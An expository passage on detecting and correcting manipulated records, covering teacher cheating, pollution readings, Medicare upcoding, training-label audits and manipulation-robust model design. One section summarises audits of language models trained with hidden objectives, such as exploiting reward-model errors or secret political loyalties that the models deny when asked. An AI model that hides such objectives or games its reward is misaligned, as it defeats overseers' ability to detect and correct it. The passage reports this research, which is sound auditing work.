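swing = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class ranked 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next has a swing of 1.71, compared with 0.5 for a class in the middle in both years.

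The other indicator is a suspicious pattern of answers. It combines four measures:

- how unlikely the class's most surprising block of identical answers is, given the children's past scores and backgrounds
- how closely the children's answers agree across the whole test
- whether that agreement is concentrated on particular questions
- whether the children miss easy questions but get hard ones right, compared with others who have the same total score

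A large swing in a class's test scores and suspiciously similar answers can each have an innocent cause. A good teacher followed by a poor one produces a swing, and a teacher who spends months on fractions may produce similar answers. The evidence of cheating is how often the two occur together. Across most of the range, classes with more suspicious answers were only slightly more likely to have an extreme swing, but among classes with the most suspicious answers, the likelihood rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt extended the weak relationship from the middle of the range to the top, and counted the classes in excess of the number it predicted as cheating.

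They estimated that cheating occurred on at least one of the four tests in 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classes a year, depending on where they set the cutoffs. They summarise this as 4 to 5 per cent. The method found no cheating when they randomly regrouped the children into imaginary classes. Cheating rose in low-achieving classes, but not in average or better ones, after Chicago began putting schools with poor reading scores on probation and holding back children who scored too low.

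The true figure is probably higher, because the method often missed cheating that the researchers simulated by changing answers themselves. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it caught the change only 4 per cent of the time. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it caught fewer than 60 per cent of cases. However, it wrongly flagged a simulated good teacher who achieved the same six-question improvement for half the class only 2 per cent of the time.

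*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how the school district let the researchers test their method on real classes in spring 2002. A few weeks after the original test, the district retested 117 classes, using its own staff and closely guarded answer sheets. Of these, 76 were under suspicion, including four that anonymous tips had identified, and the rest were for comparison. Scores for 2003 did not exist yet, so the researchers had to rely on the gains and answer patterns from 2002. The table shows reading results on a scale where a typical child gains about 15 units a year, except that it combines reading and mathematics for the randomly chosen classes.

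| Classes | Gain on original test | Change on retest | Gain remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

The most suspicious classes lost more than half their gain on the retest. Classes with large gains but ordinary answers kept their gains, so any drop in effort on a retest that didn't count can't explain the loss. The mathematics results were similar but less clear-cut. The district opened investigations into 29 classes.

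The retests confirm that the method can pick out flagrant cheating. Its estimate of how common cheating is also depends on the assumption that, in honest classes, the two indicators are related in the same way at the top of the range as in the middle. The most immediate problem is that careful cheating is harder to detect. When the researchers scattered the three changed answers instead of changing consecutive ones, the detection rate fell from 4 to 2 per cent. Both indicators also rank classes against each other, so if most classes had cheated in the same way, none of them would have stood out.

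### Measurements the recorder does not control

China's central government judges local officials partly on air pollution, and for years those officials also collected and submitted the readings without any outside check. From about 2012, the government automated the monitoring stations to send it readings in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared the figures for PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, just before and just after the change at 654 stations in 123 cities. The equipment for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so a sudden change in the figures would have to come from the reporting or from the air.

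Reported PM10 immediately jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which was 35 per cent of the average after automation. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump then, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier, and the old figures had left out about a third of the pollution. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the result and found that it held up under other ways of accounting for the weather. They found a jump in the satellite data for part of the sample, but it was too small to matter.

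Earlier studies had found signs of manipulation at an official threshold in China's pollution index, but could not establish whether it extended beyond that threshold. The jump after automation suggests that it did. Greenstone and colleagues also trained a neural network on the automated records, then used it with satellite and weather data to estimate what the earlier readings should have been.

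This kind of check stops working when recorders find a way to influence the new measurement. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, recount how officials sprayed water near automated stations and, in Xi'an, stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. A sensor surrounded by spray correctly measures the cleaner air around it, so an inspector who tested only the device would find nothing wrong.

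In 2016, the central government responded by handing the stations to six private firms. Local governments then began awarding other public contracts to the firm that ran their own stations. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted. After these contracts, reported pollution fell while the satellite measurements stayed the same. Satellites are less precise than sensors on the ground, but local officials can't influence them. Few other quantities have a comparable independent measure. For assaults, the closest is probably a survey of victims, which the police don't control but which depends on people's memory and willingness to answer.

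### Comparing recorders on similar cases

Even without a separate measurement, an analyst may have records from several organisations that face the same reward. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, worked out what a comparison between them can establish. In their model, a share *t* of an insurer's members really have a condition, and the insurer decides what share *r* to report. Reporting more cases brings in more money, but exaggeration has a cost, such as the trouble of producing evidence or the risk of a penalty. The insurer chooses *r* to maximise:

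reward for reporting r − λ × cost of exaggerating by r − t

Here λ is the insurer's *deterrence*. The lower it is, the more willing the insurer is to exaggerate. In the researchers' example, the reward is simply *r* and the cost is the square of the exaggeration. The insurer exaggerates until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at:

r = t + 1/(2λ)

An insurer with a deterrence of 10 therefore adds 5 percentage points to the true rate, and one with a deterrence of 30 adds about 1.7.

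An analyst can't work out λ from *r* alone. A reported rate of 10 per cent could come from an insurer with a true rate of zero and a deterrence of 5, a true rate of 5 per cent and a deterrence of 10, or a true rate of 9 per cent and a deterrence of 50. λ must be at least 1/(2*r*), but the record sets no upper limit. The police district's file posed the same problem, because it was consistent with two different sets of facts.

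Ranking insurers by that minimum can put them in the wrong order. The last two rows of this table follow from applying the formula to the example:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence (λ) | 10 | 30 |
| True rate | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Reported rate | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Minimum λ, judging by the report | 5 | 3.66 |
| Rate it would report for A's members | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Rate it would report for B's members | 0.17 | 0.14 |

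An auditor who relied on the minimum would investigate B, although B exaggerates less and reports more illness mainly because its members are sicker. Given the same group of members, whether its own or B's, A would report a higher rate than B. Chang and colleagues prove that in their model, when two insurers face the same cases, the one with the lower deterrence always reports more. So comparing insurers on the same cases can rank their values of λ, even though nobody can calculate those values.

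Each patient has only one insurer, so an analyst has to estimate what another insurer would have reported. One way is to train a model that uses the patient's characteristics and the insurer's identity to predict whether a diagnosis appears in the file. The analyst then changes only the insurer and averages the difference in the predictions over many patients. Repeating this for every pair of insurers gives a ranking of the insurers.

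Chang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 20 recorders. In one setting, recorders handled very different kinds of cases, and an auditor could check only seven of them. The best version of the method put 86 per cent of the five worst offenders among those seven, compared with 52 per cent for a standard method that looks for unusual records. When recorders handled similar cases, the method lost this advantage. Ranking recorders by how much they reported could be worse than choosing at random if the worst offenders had the healthiest patients. The simulation was designed to satisfy all the method's assumptions, so it could not test how well the method works when those assumptions fail.

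The test on real Medicare records is much weaker evidence. The researchers lacked data from private insurers, so they used records from about 38,000 people in traditional Medicare and ranked American states by how readily their health care providers recorded uncomplicated diabetes. They had no true ranking to check theirs against, so they compared it with 104 state health care statistics. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of more upcoding. But the largest of the five was only 0.29, and only that one was statistically significant (p < 0.05). Among 104 statistics, about five would be expected to reach significance by chance even if none were related to the ranking.

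The assumption most likely to fail is that the file includes everything relevant about the patients. If one insurer's members are sicker in ways the file omits, that insurer will appear to exaggerate. The method also attributes all remaining differences to manipulation, so it would penalise an insurer for having more thorough doctors or coders with a different style. Finally, a ranking doesn't show how much anyone exaggerates, because some insurer will rank first even if all of them are honest or all of them cheat.

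### The missing effects of a false diagnosis

Estimating the amount of misreporting also requires evidence of what happens to patients after a diagnosis. Heart failure makes a patient more likely to need expensive care or to die, but a false record of it does not. In *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025) use this difference to separate false entries from real changes in health. When an insurer reports more heart failure, the diagnosis should be followed by expensive care or death about as often as usual if the new cases are real, and less often if many of them are false.

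The misreporting rate, *m*, follows from three quantities, all of which compare people who are alike on the other recorded features:

- *T*, the true effect: how much the condition would change the later outcome, on average, if everyone with the entry really had it
- *A*, the apparent effect: the actual difference in outcome between people with and without the entry
- *D*, the true effect that the condition would have on people who don't have it, who are the group from which false entries come

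For a share *m* of the people with the entry, the condition is absent and its effect *D* is missing. So:

A = T − mD

m = (T − A) ÷ D

In the clinic example, the condition adds $10,000 to anyone's costs and the fitted weight is $8,000, so *m* is ($10,000 − $8,000) ÷ $10,000, or 0.2.

Using *D* rather than *T* matters when a condition affects some people more than others. Suppose it costs $10,000 in the real patients but would cost $6,000 in the healthier people whom the clinics falsely record as having it. If a fifth of the entries are false, *T* is $9,200 and *A* is $8,000. Dividing the $1,200 gap by *D*, which is $6,000, gives the correct 0.2, but dividing it by *T* would give 0.13.

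The manipulated file supplies *A* but not the true effects. To estimate those, Zapzalka and colleagues need a second set of records, made by people with no incentive to misreport. They assume that the condition has the same effect on similar people in both sets. The second set then shows the condition's true cost, and therefore whether the clinics' $8,000 reflects false entries or a milder condition.

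The first test of the method used simulated loan fraud. It combined the age, sex, education and marital status of 30,000 real credit card customers with simulated data on whether each person had a job, whether they lied about it, and a later outcome that depended on the truth. The method's estimates of the misreporting rate stayed close to the true rate even when many applicants had really found work. A method that compared only how often people claimed to have a job couldn't distinguish new jobs from lies. A method that looked for unusual records couldn't detect the lies at all, because the false applications looked ordinary.

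Their Medicare test used 166,539 people who moved from traditional Medicare in 2018 to a private plan in 2019. The later outcome was death during 2019. The researchers could match these people on diagnoses from 2018, before a private insurer could influence their files. They took the true effects from people who had stayed in traditional Medicare.

Because they didn't know the true misreporting rate, they checked their method on diagnoses that don't affect payment, which an insurer has no reason to invent. The estimated misreporting rates for the two they tested were not significantly different from zero, while the estimates for two diagnoses that raise payments, including protein-calorie malnutrition, were clearly above zero. For one payment-raising diagnosis, they also made separate estimates for each of the four largest insurers and for all the others combined. Two of those five estimates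 were significantly above zero.

This is better evidence than the state ranking because the unpaid diagnoses could have exposed a fault in the method. But it covers only four diagnoses, chosen partly because they strongly predict death. The method needs diagnoses that strongly predict the outcome because it divides by *D*. If the condition costs $10,000 and the measured gap is off by $500, the misreporting rate is off by 0.05. If the condition costs $1,000, the same error shifts the rate by 0.5. Death would therefore be a poor outcome for detecting false reports of a condition that predicts it weakly, such as mild depression.

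The assumption of equal effects is doubtful for private insurers, which argue that they find illness earlier and treat it better. Suppose 80 of an insurer's 100 diabetes entries are for patients who cost $10,000 more, and 20 are for real but mild cases that cost $5,000 more. The apparent effect is $9,000, so the method estimates a misreporting rate of 10 per cent even though every entry is true. Better treatment could also produce a false estimate by making a real illness less deadly. The unpaid diagnoses are partial evidence against this objection, since better care should have weakened their effects too, but an insurer may well look hardest for mild cases of the conditions it is paid for.

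The method also assumes that false entries fall at random on similar people who don't have the condition. They may instead go to people who are already somewhat ill in ways that aren't recorded in the file. That pattern raised the clinics' fitted weight to $8,600, and under it the method estimates a misreporting rate of 0.14 instead of 0.2.

A false record can also change later outcomes. Dee and colleagues found that inflating a New York student's exam score raised the chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, because students needed the score to graduate. An analyst who checked scores against graduation would therefore mistake some false scores for true ones. The outcome used for the check has to depend on the patient's or student's real condition, not on a decision based on the record.

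### Finding records made without the incentive

In New York, Chicago and China, the most convincing evidence came from records that the original recorders could no longer easily alter. The estimator for false diagnoses cannot produce a figure without such records, which can be hard to find.

Two teams with many of the same members make different assumptions about traditional Medicare's records. Zapzalka and colleagues treat them as honest because the government pays for the care directly. In the state ranking, Chang and colleagues assume that providers may exaggerate diagnoses to secure extra payment. The incentive may be weaker there than in private plans but still present, and accountable care organisations have since given some of the programme's doctors a reason to record more illness.

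Even moderate manipulation in the supposedly honest records can hide much of the misreporting. If 10 per cent of the diagnoses in them are false, the condition appears to cost $9,000 instead of $10,000. Comparing this with the private insurers' $8,000 gives a misreporting rate of 11 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. If both sets of records had the same share of false diagnoses, the estimate would be zero.

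Using records from before the reward existed avoids this problem, but the effect of an illness can change over time. If a cheaper drug reduced the cost of the illness from $10,000 to $8,000, a comparison with the old records would suggest that a fifth of the new diagnoses were false, even if every doctor had been honest.

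## Detecting wrong labels from the trained model

Records made without the incentive are often unavailable. A hospital that buys a prediction model, or a regulator that inspects one, may receive only the model and its labelled training data. An auditor can still find some wrong labels from these, because a label that contradicts those of similar cases affects the model in a detectable way. Labels altered for a reward are harder to find because they tend to agree with one another.

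### Why memorised errors look correct

An image classifier gives each possible label a probability. Training reduces the *loss*, which is high when the recorded label has a low probability *p*:

loss = −ln(p)

Early in training, a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" stands out because its loss is high. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.05, the loss is about 3. But a large network that trains for long enough also memorises the exceptions in its data. Once it gives "dog" a probability of 0.999 for that photograph, the loss falls to 0.001, as low as for a correctly labelled photograph of a dog.

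The *gradient* shrinks too. It measures how quickly the loss would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly, and each training step uses it to adjust those parameters. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the size of the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, which falls from 0.95 to 0.001 for the mislabelled cat.

They measured the effect using the least accurate set of human labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs. In a sample of 5,000, 39.4 per cent of the labels were wrong. After two passes through the training data, a network disagreed with 39.5 per cent of the sampled labels, so counting disagreements gave almost the correct error rate. After 40 passes, it disagreed with only 0.6 per cent.

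An auditor should ask for a copy of the model saved early in training. On these labels, the loss in the copy saved after two passes separated wrong labels from right ones better than any score Li and colleagues calculated from the finished network. But a developer may not have kept an early copy.

### The label-swap audit

Li and colleagues designed the *label-swap audit*, published in November 2026, for cases where only the finished model is available. It ignores the size of each example's gradient and uses its pattern across the parameters:

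1. Compute the gradient for each training example with its recorded label, using a selection of parameters from the later layers (about 3 million in one network). Drop the minus signs and divide each entry by the total. Entries of 3, −1 and 0 become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Entries a thousand times smaller give the same pattern, so memorisation no longer hides the example by shrinking its gradient.
2. Average the patterns of all examples that have the same recorded label. This gives one average pattern per class. When comparing an example with its own class, leave that example out of the average.
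3. Find the other class whose average is most similar to the example's pattern.
4. Give the example that class as its label and compute its pattern again.
5. Calculate a *margin* for each of the two labels: the similarity between the example's pattern under that label and the label's class average, minus its similarity to the closest other class. If the new label has the larger margin, flag the example and propose the new label as a correction.

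The method works because the pattern depends on both the photograph and the label. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" activates the network like a cat, but the label produces the corrections for a dog, so the pattern matches neither class well. Changing the label to "cat" makes the corrections agree with the activations.

After the network had memorised 99 per cent of the wrong labels in the least accurate CIFAR-10 set, the audit could still distinguish most of them from right labels. Given one wrong and one right label picked at random, the audit would rate the wrong one as more suspicious with a probability of 0.965. The probability was 0.757 using the loss instead, 0.748 using the size of the gradient, and 0.747 using *self-influence*, an older score that estimates how strongly an example affects the network's prediction for that same example.

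The audit was much weaker on text, with an average score of 0.723 over nine combinations of language model and dataset, although the other scores from the finished models averaged below 0.58. Li and colleagues tested only photographs and text, so it is uncertain how well the audit would work on tables of billing codes or response times.

### How many errors the audit finds

The share of examples that the audit flags also serves as an estimate of the error rate. It depends on *recall*, the share of wrong labels that the audit flags, and *precision*, the share of flagged labels that really are wrong:

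share flagged = true error rate × recall ÷ precision

For one network trained on CIFAR-10, the audit flagged between 54 and 96 per cent as many labels as were really wrong:

| Source of errors | Labels really wrong | Labels flagged | Flagged as a share of wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, most accurate set | 8.3% | 4.5% | 54% |
| People, middle set | 16.5% | 11.8% | 72% |
| People, least accurate set | 39.4% | 28.9% | 73% |
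| Random changes | 20.3% | 19.4% | 96% |
| Random changes, heavier | 58.4% | 54.8% | 94% |

At least 93 per cent of the flagged labels in these tests were wrong, so the share of labels the audit flags is close to a guaranteed minimum for the share that are wrong. A buyer willing to accept 10 per cent wrong labels could reject a file in which the audit flagged 15 per cent. The guarantee is weaker for some data, such as photographs of food with labels taken from web searches, where between a fifth and a quarter of the flags were mistaken.

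The audit does worse on human errors because people confuse things that look alike. In the human labels for CIFAR-100, 35 per cent of the errors named something in the same broad group, such as the wrong kind of tree. The audit caught 28 per cent of these errors and 54 per cent of the others. In a test with 1,000 species of plants and animals, it caught 97 per cent of the labels the researchers had changed to a random species, but only 49 per cent of those changed to a related one. This seriously limits the audit's use on payment records, where a false diagnosis is likely to resemble the true one.

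### Confident learning

*Confident learning*, a widely used alternative, avoids the problem of memorisation by training new models. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) explains that the method splits the data into several parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so no model is used to check labels it has memorised. The method then sets a threshold for each class, usually the average probability that the models give the class among examples recorded as belonging to it. If a photograph is labelled "dog" but its predicted probability of being a cat exceeds the threshold for "cat", it counts as a probable cat. According to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), the method tabulates these counts by recorded and probable label to estimate how often each kind of error occurs.

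Li and colleagues compared the two methods on 11 sets of photographs with wrong labels. These are the averages, except that the times are for the CIFAR photographs:

| | Confident learning | Label-swap audit |
|---|---|---|
| Additional models to train | 4 | 0 |
| Time | about 23 minutes | 14 seconds |
| Chance of rating a wrong label as more suspicious | 0.969 | 0.958 |
| Flagged labels that were wrong | 85% | 94% |
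| Number flagged, relative to number wrong | 93% | 74% |
| Accuracy after removing flagged examples and retraining | 90.3% | 90.2% |

When nothing was removed, accuracy was 77.3 per cent. Confident learning is better for estimating the total number of errors, if the auditor can train new models. The label-swap audit is better when a false accusation would do serious harm.

The audit's advantage was larger when errors went in a consistent direction. In one test, the researchers relabelled 40 per cent of the images in every CIFAR-100 class as a particular similar class. The audit had a 0.935 chance of rating a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one, compared with 0.691 for confident learning. Of the labels that confident learning flagged, 44 per cent were correct.

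Confident learning can fail almost completely when real label errors follow a pattern. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) examined 400,000 scanned pages from litigation against American tobacco companies. The pages are sorted into 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice, but the collection's creators never published definitions of them. Seven volunteers checked every page over about two years and found that roughly 10.5 per cent of the labels were wrong. The same mistakes recurred. Among pages wrongly labelled as letters, 84 per cent of those the reviewers could assign to another category were memos.

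In the test set, 11.8 per cent of the labels were wrong or doubtful, but confident learning estimated only 2.0 to 6.0 per cent, depending on the model. It flagged between 10.5 and 22.8 per cent of the bad labels. With the most accurate model, it gave the lowest estimate and flagged the fewest bad labels. Larson and Leach explain that a model trained on labels that follow a mistaken convention learns the convention and then predicts it with confidence. For example, most of the collection's placeholder pages, which carry the notice "image not available online", are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers trained on the original labels classified every placeholder in the test set as an advertisement, including 11 that had other labels.

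### Consistent manipulation

Reporting incentives push similar cases towards the same false label, as happened with the tobacco papers, although nobody mislabelled those for a reward. This could defeat the label-swap audit too, because it calculates the class averages from the recorded labels. If enough similar cases have the same false label, the average for that class shifts towards them. Li and colleagues did not test labels altered for gain, so this is an inference from their other experiments.

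Those experiments show that the audit can tolerate some shift. When random changes made 58 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the class averages moved so far that counting examples with negative margins after two passes gave an estimated error rate of only 4 per cent. Swapping the labels and comparing the two margins gave an estimate of 59 per cent. But the errors were spread over nine wrong classes, so correct examples were still the largest group in each class. In the tests with consistent errors, 60 per cent of the examples in each affected class kept their correct label.

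The ambulance dispatcher labels all 30 village calls of eight to nine minutes "on time", which leaves no such correct examples. Each altered call therefore has 29 similar calls in its recorded class and none in its true class, so the audit would probably not flag it.

An early copy of the model may not help here either. Networks tend to learn widely shared patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a consistent manipulation could be among the first things they learn. In the test with 1,000 species, the network had learned only 0.2 per cent of the labels changed at random after two passes, but 23 per cent of those changed to a particular related species.

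The audit is more likely to find the false labels from the clinics that recorded a condition falsely for 25 patients and correctly for 100. Many similar patients without the condition still have correct records, so the false entries may stand out. They are less likely to stand out if the clinics marked every patient who shared some feature, such as a borderline blood test. An audit of this kind also cannot distinguish a manipulated file from an identical honest one.

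The audit could also fail where false labels are concentrated in one class, as they were with the degraded photographs that Islam and colleagues used. If most examples in a class don't belong there, its average may poorly represent the ones that do.

The label-swap audit can also run without showing the auditor any records. The data's owner computes the patterns and sends the auditor a few numbers per example, 24 for a file with ten classes. Li and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct photographs from these numbers, and only 0.67 per cent of its reconstructions were closer to the original photograph than to any of 999 others. Keeping records private in this way would be useful for medical files, but the audit depends on the owner computing the numbers honestly. An insurer that altered its diagnoses for money would also have a reason to alter the numbers.

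### Tracing behaviour to training examples

*Data attribution* looks for the training examples responsible for something a model does. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it as estimating how the model's output would change if developers removed a training example or changed its weight. The direct method is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the results, but this takes too much computation to repeat for every example in a language model's training data.

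*Influence functions* use the gradients of the finished model to estimate how a training example affects a behaviour. A simplified version multiplies the gradient of the example by the gradient of the behaviour, entry by entry, and adds the results. If the gradients are (2, −1) and (3, 1), the score is 6 − 1, or 5. A positive score means a small training step on the example would make the behaviour more likely. Full influence functions also account for how the parameters interact. Another method, TracIn, adds up such scores over copies of the model saved during training.

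In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested how well attribution methods find harmful examples in the training data of language models. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations, then gave each method a separate set of unsafe examples to trace back to the training data. The methods did substantially worse when the harmless data included safe responses to similar requests, such as refusals. No method was best at every task in the benchmark, and on some tasks a simple alternative, such as a language model that classifies the text directly, did as well or better.

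The scores can also be misleading about cause and effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes recent findings that, in large language models, influence estimates can correspond only weakly to what happens when developers remove or reweight the examples. Different methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A company accused of training on manipulated records would have an incentive to do this, so an auditor should choose the methods before seeing the results.

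A more basic difficulty is that attribution starts from a particular behaviour of the model, and usually someone has to know that the behaviour is wrong. The experiments in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) include a file of 5,000 training records, 1,000 with corrupted answers or reasoning, but also supply 500 clean records. An auditor with only the ambulance service's file has no records known to be clean. If the auditor asked which examples led the model to predict a prompt ambulance for the village, attribution would return past calls from the village without distinguishing the altered ones from the rest.

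Attribution becomes more useful once the auditor has confirmed one error. If a vehicle's location log proves that a crew took eight and a half minutes on a call marked "on time", the auditor could look for the training examples that most influenced the prediction for that call. The auditor could check those examples against the logs first, since the altered near misses should be among them.

### Auditing the model alone

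Without the training data, an auditor cannot compare labels or trace behaviour to particular examples. The auditor can only test how the model responds to different inputs and, with access to its parameters, study its internal activity.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested such investigations in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a language model about errors in reward models and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that its training had never rewarded. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and they discovered its objective of exploiting reward-model errors. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. One experiment with four teams can't establish how much each kind of access helped, but the result suggests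 that auditors are likely to miss problems if they can only converse with a model.

*AuditBench* (2026) extended the approach to 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, that the models did not admit to when asked directly. Models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations were harder to audit than models that had learned it from documents. An AI investigator did best with tools that generated many varied prompts for the model, while tools for examining the model's internal activity helped less. Varied prompts matter because misbehaviour can depend on the format of a request, as it did in the GPT-4o model trained partly on insecure code. Every method in the measurement-tampering benchmark did worse than a model trained on the true answers, so examining internal activity does not fully replace having those answers.

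These audits look for behaviour that an investigator would recognise as wrong. A model fitted to altered ambulance times may have no hidden objective, because it predicts the recorded label as its developers intended. An auditor could still invent calls at increasing distances and see where the prediction changes from "on time" to "late". If it changes at the distance that crews cover in nine minutes, the model has probably learned the dispatcher's rule. But the auditor would first need to know how far crews travel in eight minutes and in nine, and could not reliably get those distances from the model or the altered file.

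## Building models that withstand manipulated records

Audits of the labels or the model will rarely find every false entry, and recorders can keep making new ones once the model is in use. An organisation that still needs a model can design it to lose less accuracy to manipulation, or change who makes the records and what they stand to gain. Design helps more with manipulated features than with manipulated labels, because a model can allow for an inflated input, but correcting a false label requires an accurate record from another source.

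### Relying less on a manipulable feature

The more weight a model puts on a feature, the more a recorder gains by inflating it. Lowering the weight makes less use of the feature's information, but it also gives recorders less reason to distort it. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out when the reduced distortion outweighs the lost information.

Suppose the true outcome equals a single feature *x*, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The model predicts *w* times the reported feature, and every recorder inflates the feature by *w*, because a heavier weight makes inflation more rewarding. Then:

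error = w(x + w) − x = (w − 1)x + w²

average squared error = (w − 1)² + w⁴

The first term is the error from underusing the feature, and the second is the error from the inflation. Full weight (*w* = 1) would give no error if the records were not manipulated, but here it gives an error of 1, which is no better than ignoring the feature. The error is lowest, at about 0.29, when *w* is 0.59.

An intercept can remove even this error, because equal inflation shifts every figure by the same amount and destroys no information. If everyone inflates by 1, a model that puts full weight on the reported figure predicts *x* + 1, and subtracting 1 makes every prediction exactly right.

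Unequal inflation does destroy information. Suppose half the recorders are honest and the other half inflate by 2*w*. The average inflation is still *w*, and an intercept of −w² still cancels it on average, but each prediction is now off by w² in one direction or the other. The average squared error is again (w − 1)² + w⁴, and this time no intercept can reduce it. Frankel and Kartik's own numerical example has the same error formula:

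| Choice of weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the feature | 0 | 1.00 |
| Best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Weight that refitting settles on | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Weight from honest records | 1 | 1.00 |

A weight of 0.68 is the best fit to the data that result from using it, so all of its error comes from information that manipulation has destroyed. Lowering the weight to 0.59 reduces that error from 0.32 to 0.26 and adds only 0.03 from underusing the information that remains. Frankel and Kartik prove that, in their model, the best weight is always below any positive weight that refitting could settle on.

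Keeping the weight at 0.59 is difficult. An analyst who refits the model to data gathered at that weight will get 0.74 and may conclude that the model underweights a useful feature. A bank that underweights credit data loses out to competitors that use the data fully, so Frankel and Kartik expect a competitive market to end up at the higher weight. A single large payer such as Medicare can more easily keep a weight low.

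The advice also depends on who manipulates. If the people with the lowest true values inflate the most, as sellers of poor products may do when they buy fake reviews, the reported values end up closer together than the true ones. The best weight can then be above 1, because a weight above 1 spreads the values out again.

The best defence also depends on how records can be manipulated. Gamba and Hennesy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, consider borrowers who can either inflate a figure by a fixed amount or leave it alone. If only some of them inflate it, the lender can't tell a good figure from an inflated one. When the figure predicts repayment strongly enough, the lender does best to give it more weight than it would have without manipulation, so that every borrower inflates it, and then to lower the intercept to offset the inflation. Predictions become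 as accurate as if manipulation were impossible, though every borrower has wasted effort on inflating the figure. This would not work for a yes-or-no diagnosis, because if every patient's record contained the diagnosis, the model couldn't use it to tell patients apart.

### Fitting a model to the manipulation it will cause

Hennessy and Goodhart, who derived the bias in models that ignore manipulation, also propose a way to correct for it in advance. Their method needs honest training data and the cost of manipulating each feature:

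1. Choose a candidate set of weights.
2. Work out how far people would manipulate each feature if the model used those weights, and alter the training data to match.
3. Measure how well the candidate predicts the true outcomes from the altered data.

The statistician repeats this for other candidates and keeps the best. In the one-feature example, the method gives the feature full weight and an intercept of −1 when everyone inflates equally. It gives a weight of 0.59 if the statistician knows that half the recorders are honest and half inflate by 2*w*.

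The right correction depends on what makes manipulation difficult. If the difficulty depends on the amount added, the correction lowers the intercept and leaves the weights unchanged. The model with weights of 3 and 4, whose scores were all 2.5 too high, would need an intercept 2.5 lower.

If the difficulty of manipulating a figure depends on the percentage added, the weights themselves have to fall. Suppose the correct weight for an honest figure is 3, and people raise the figure by a quarter of its value for each unit of weight. If the model used a weight of 3, they would raise the figure by 75 per cent, and the true figure would count as if its weight were 5.25. With a weight of 2, they raise it by half, and 2 × 1.5 gives the correct 3. Such a weight doesn't always exist. If the correct weight for an honest figure were −2, people would shrink the figure instead, and no weight could restore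 its true effect.

Even when a model predicts accurately by cancelling the average effect of manipulation, people keep wasting resources on it because anyone who stopped would get a worse score. Hennessy and Goodhart show that averaging different models can reduce this waste. If one model puts a weight of 4 on one feature and another puts 4 on a different feature, their average puts 2 on each. The sum of the squared weights falls from 16 to 8, and spending on manipulation halves with it.

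The difficulty of manipulating records is hard to know. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) estimates it from data, using a method meant to work even when people know the decision rule, and tests the method in a field experiment in Kenya. Unmanipulated training data may be harder to get. A planner who has only the ambulance dispatcher's file cannot complete the third step, because the file doesn't contain the true outcomes.

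### When to drop a feature

A payer that can't redesign its whole formula may still be able to remove features, as CMS did when it stopped paying for malnutrition and angina, or shrink their weights. In *Strategic Feature Selection*, Kaur, Patil and colleagues (June 2026) examine how to combine the two approaches. In their model, an organisation inflates each feature in proportion to its weight and to how easy it is to manipulate. The payer fits a ridge regression, which shrinks the weights with a single penalty, to honest records and doesn't adjust the intercept for manipulation. Kaur and colleagues find that dropping features simply because they are easy to manipulate is generally a mistake.

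In the one-feature example, dropping the feature gives an error of 1, while keeping it at a weight of 0.59 gives 0.29. With two independent features that are equally useful and equally easy to inflate, the best common weight is 0.5 and the error is 0.75. Dropping either one raises the error to about 1.29, even with the best weight on the other.

Ridge regression works less well when some features are much easier to manipulate than others. Suppose two features are equally useful, and recorders inflate the first by nine times the weight the model gives it but can't alter the second. A single penalty shrinks both weights together, so the lowest error it can reach is about 1.41. Dropping the first feature and using the second at full weight reduces the error to 1. Using a separate penalty for each feature would reduce it further, to about 0.76, with a weight of 0.17 on the first.

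The case for dropping a manipulable feature is stronger when another feature is a good substitute for it. In one of Kaur and colleagues' examples, a manipulable feature has a correlation of 0.98 with one that is harder to manipulate. When the payer is unsure how easily recorders can manipulate the first feature, the worst-case added error is 0.24 if the model uses both features and shrinks their weights, and 0.17 if it uses only the substitute, with some shrinkage.

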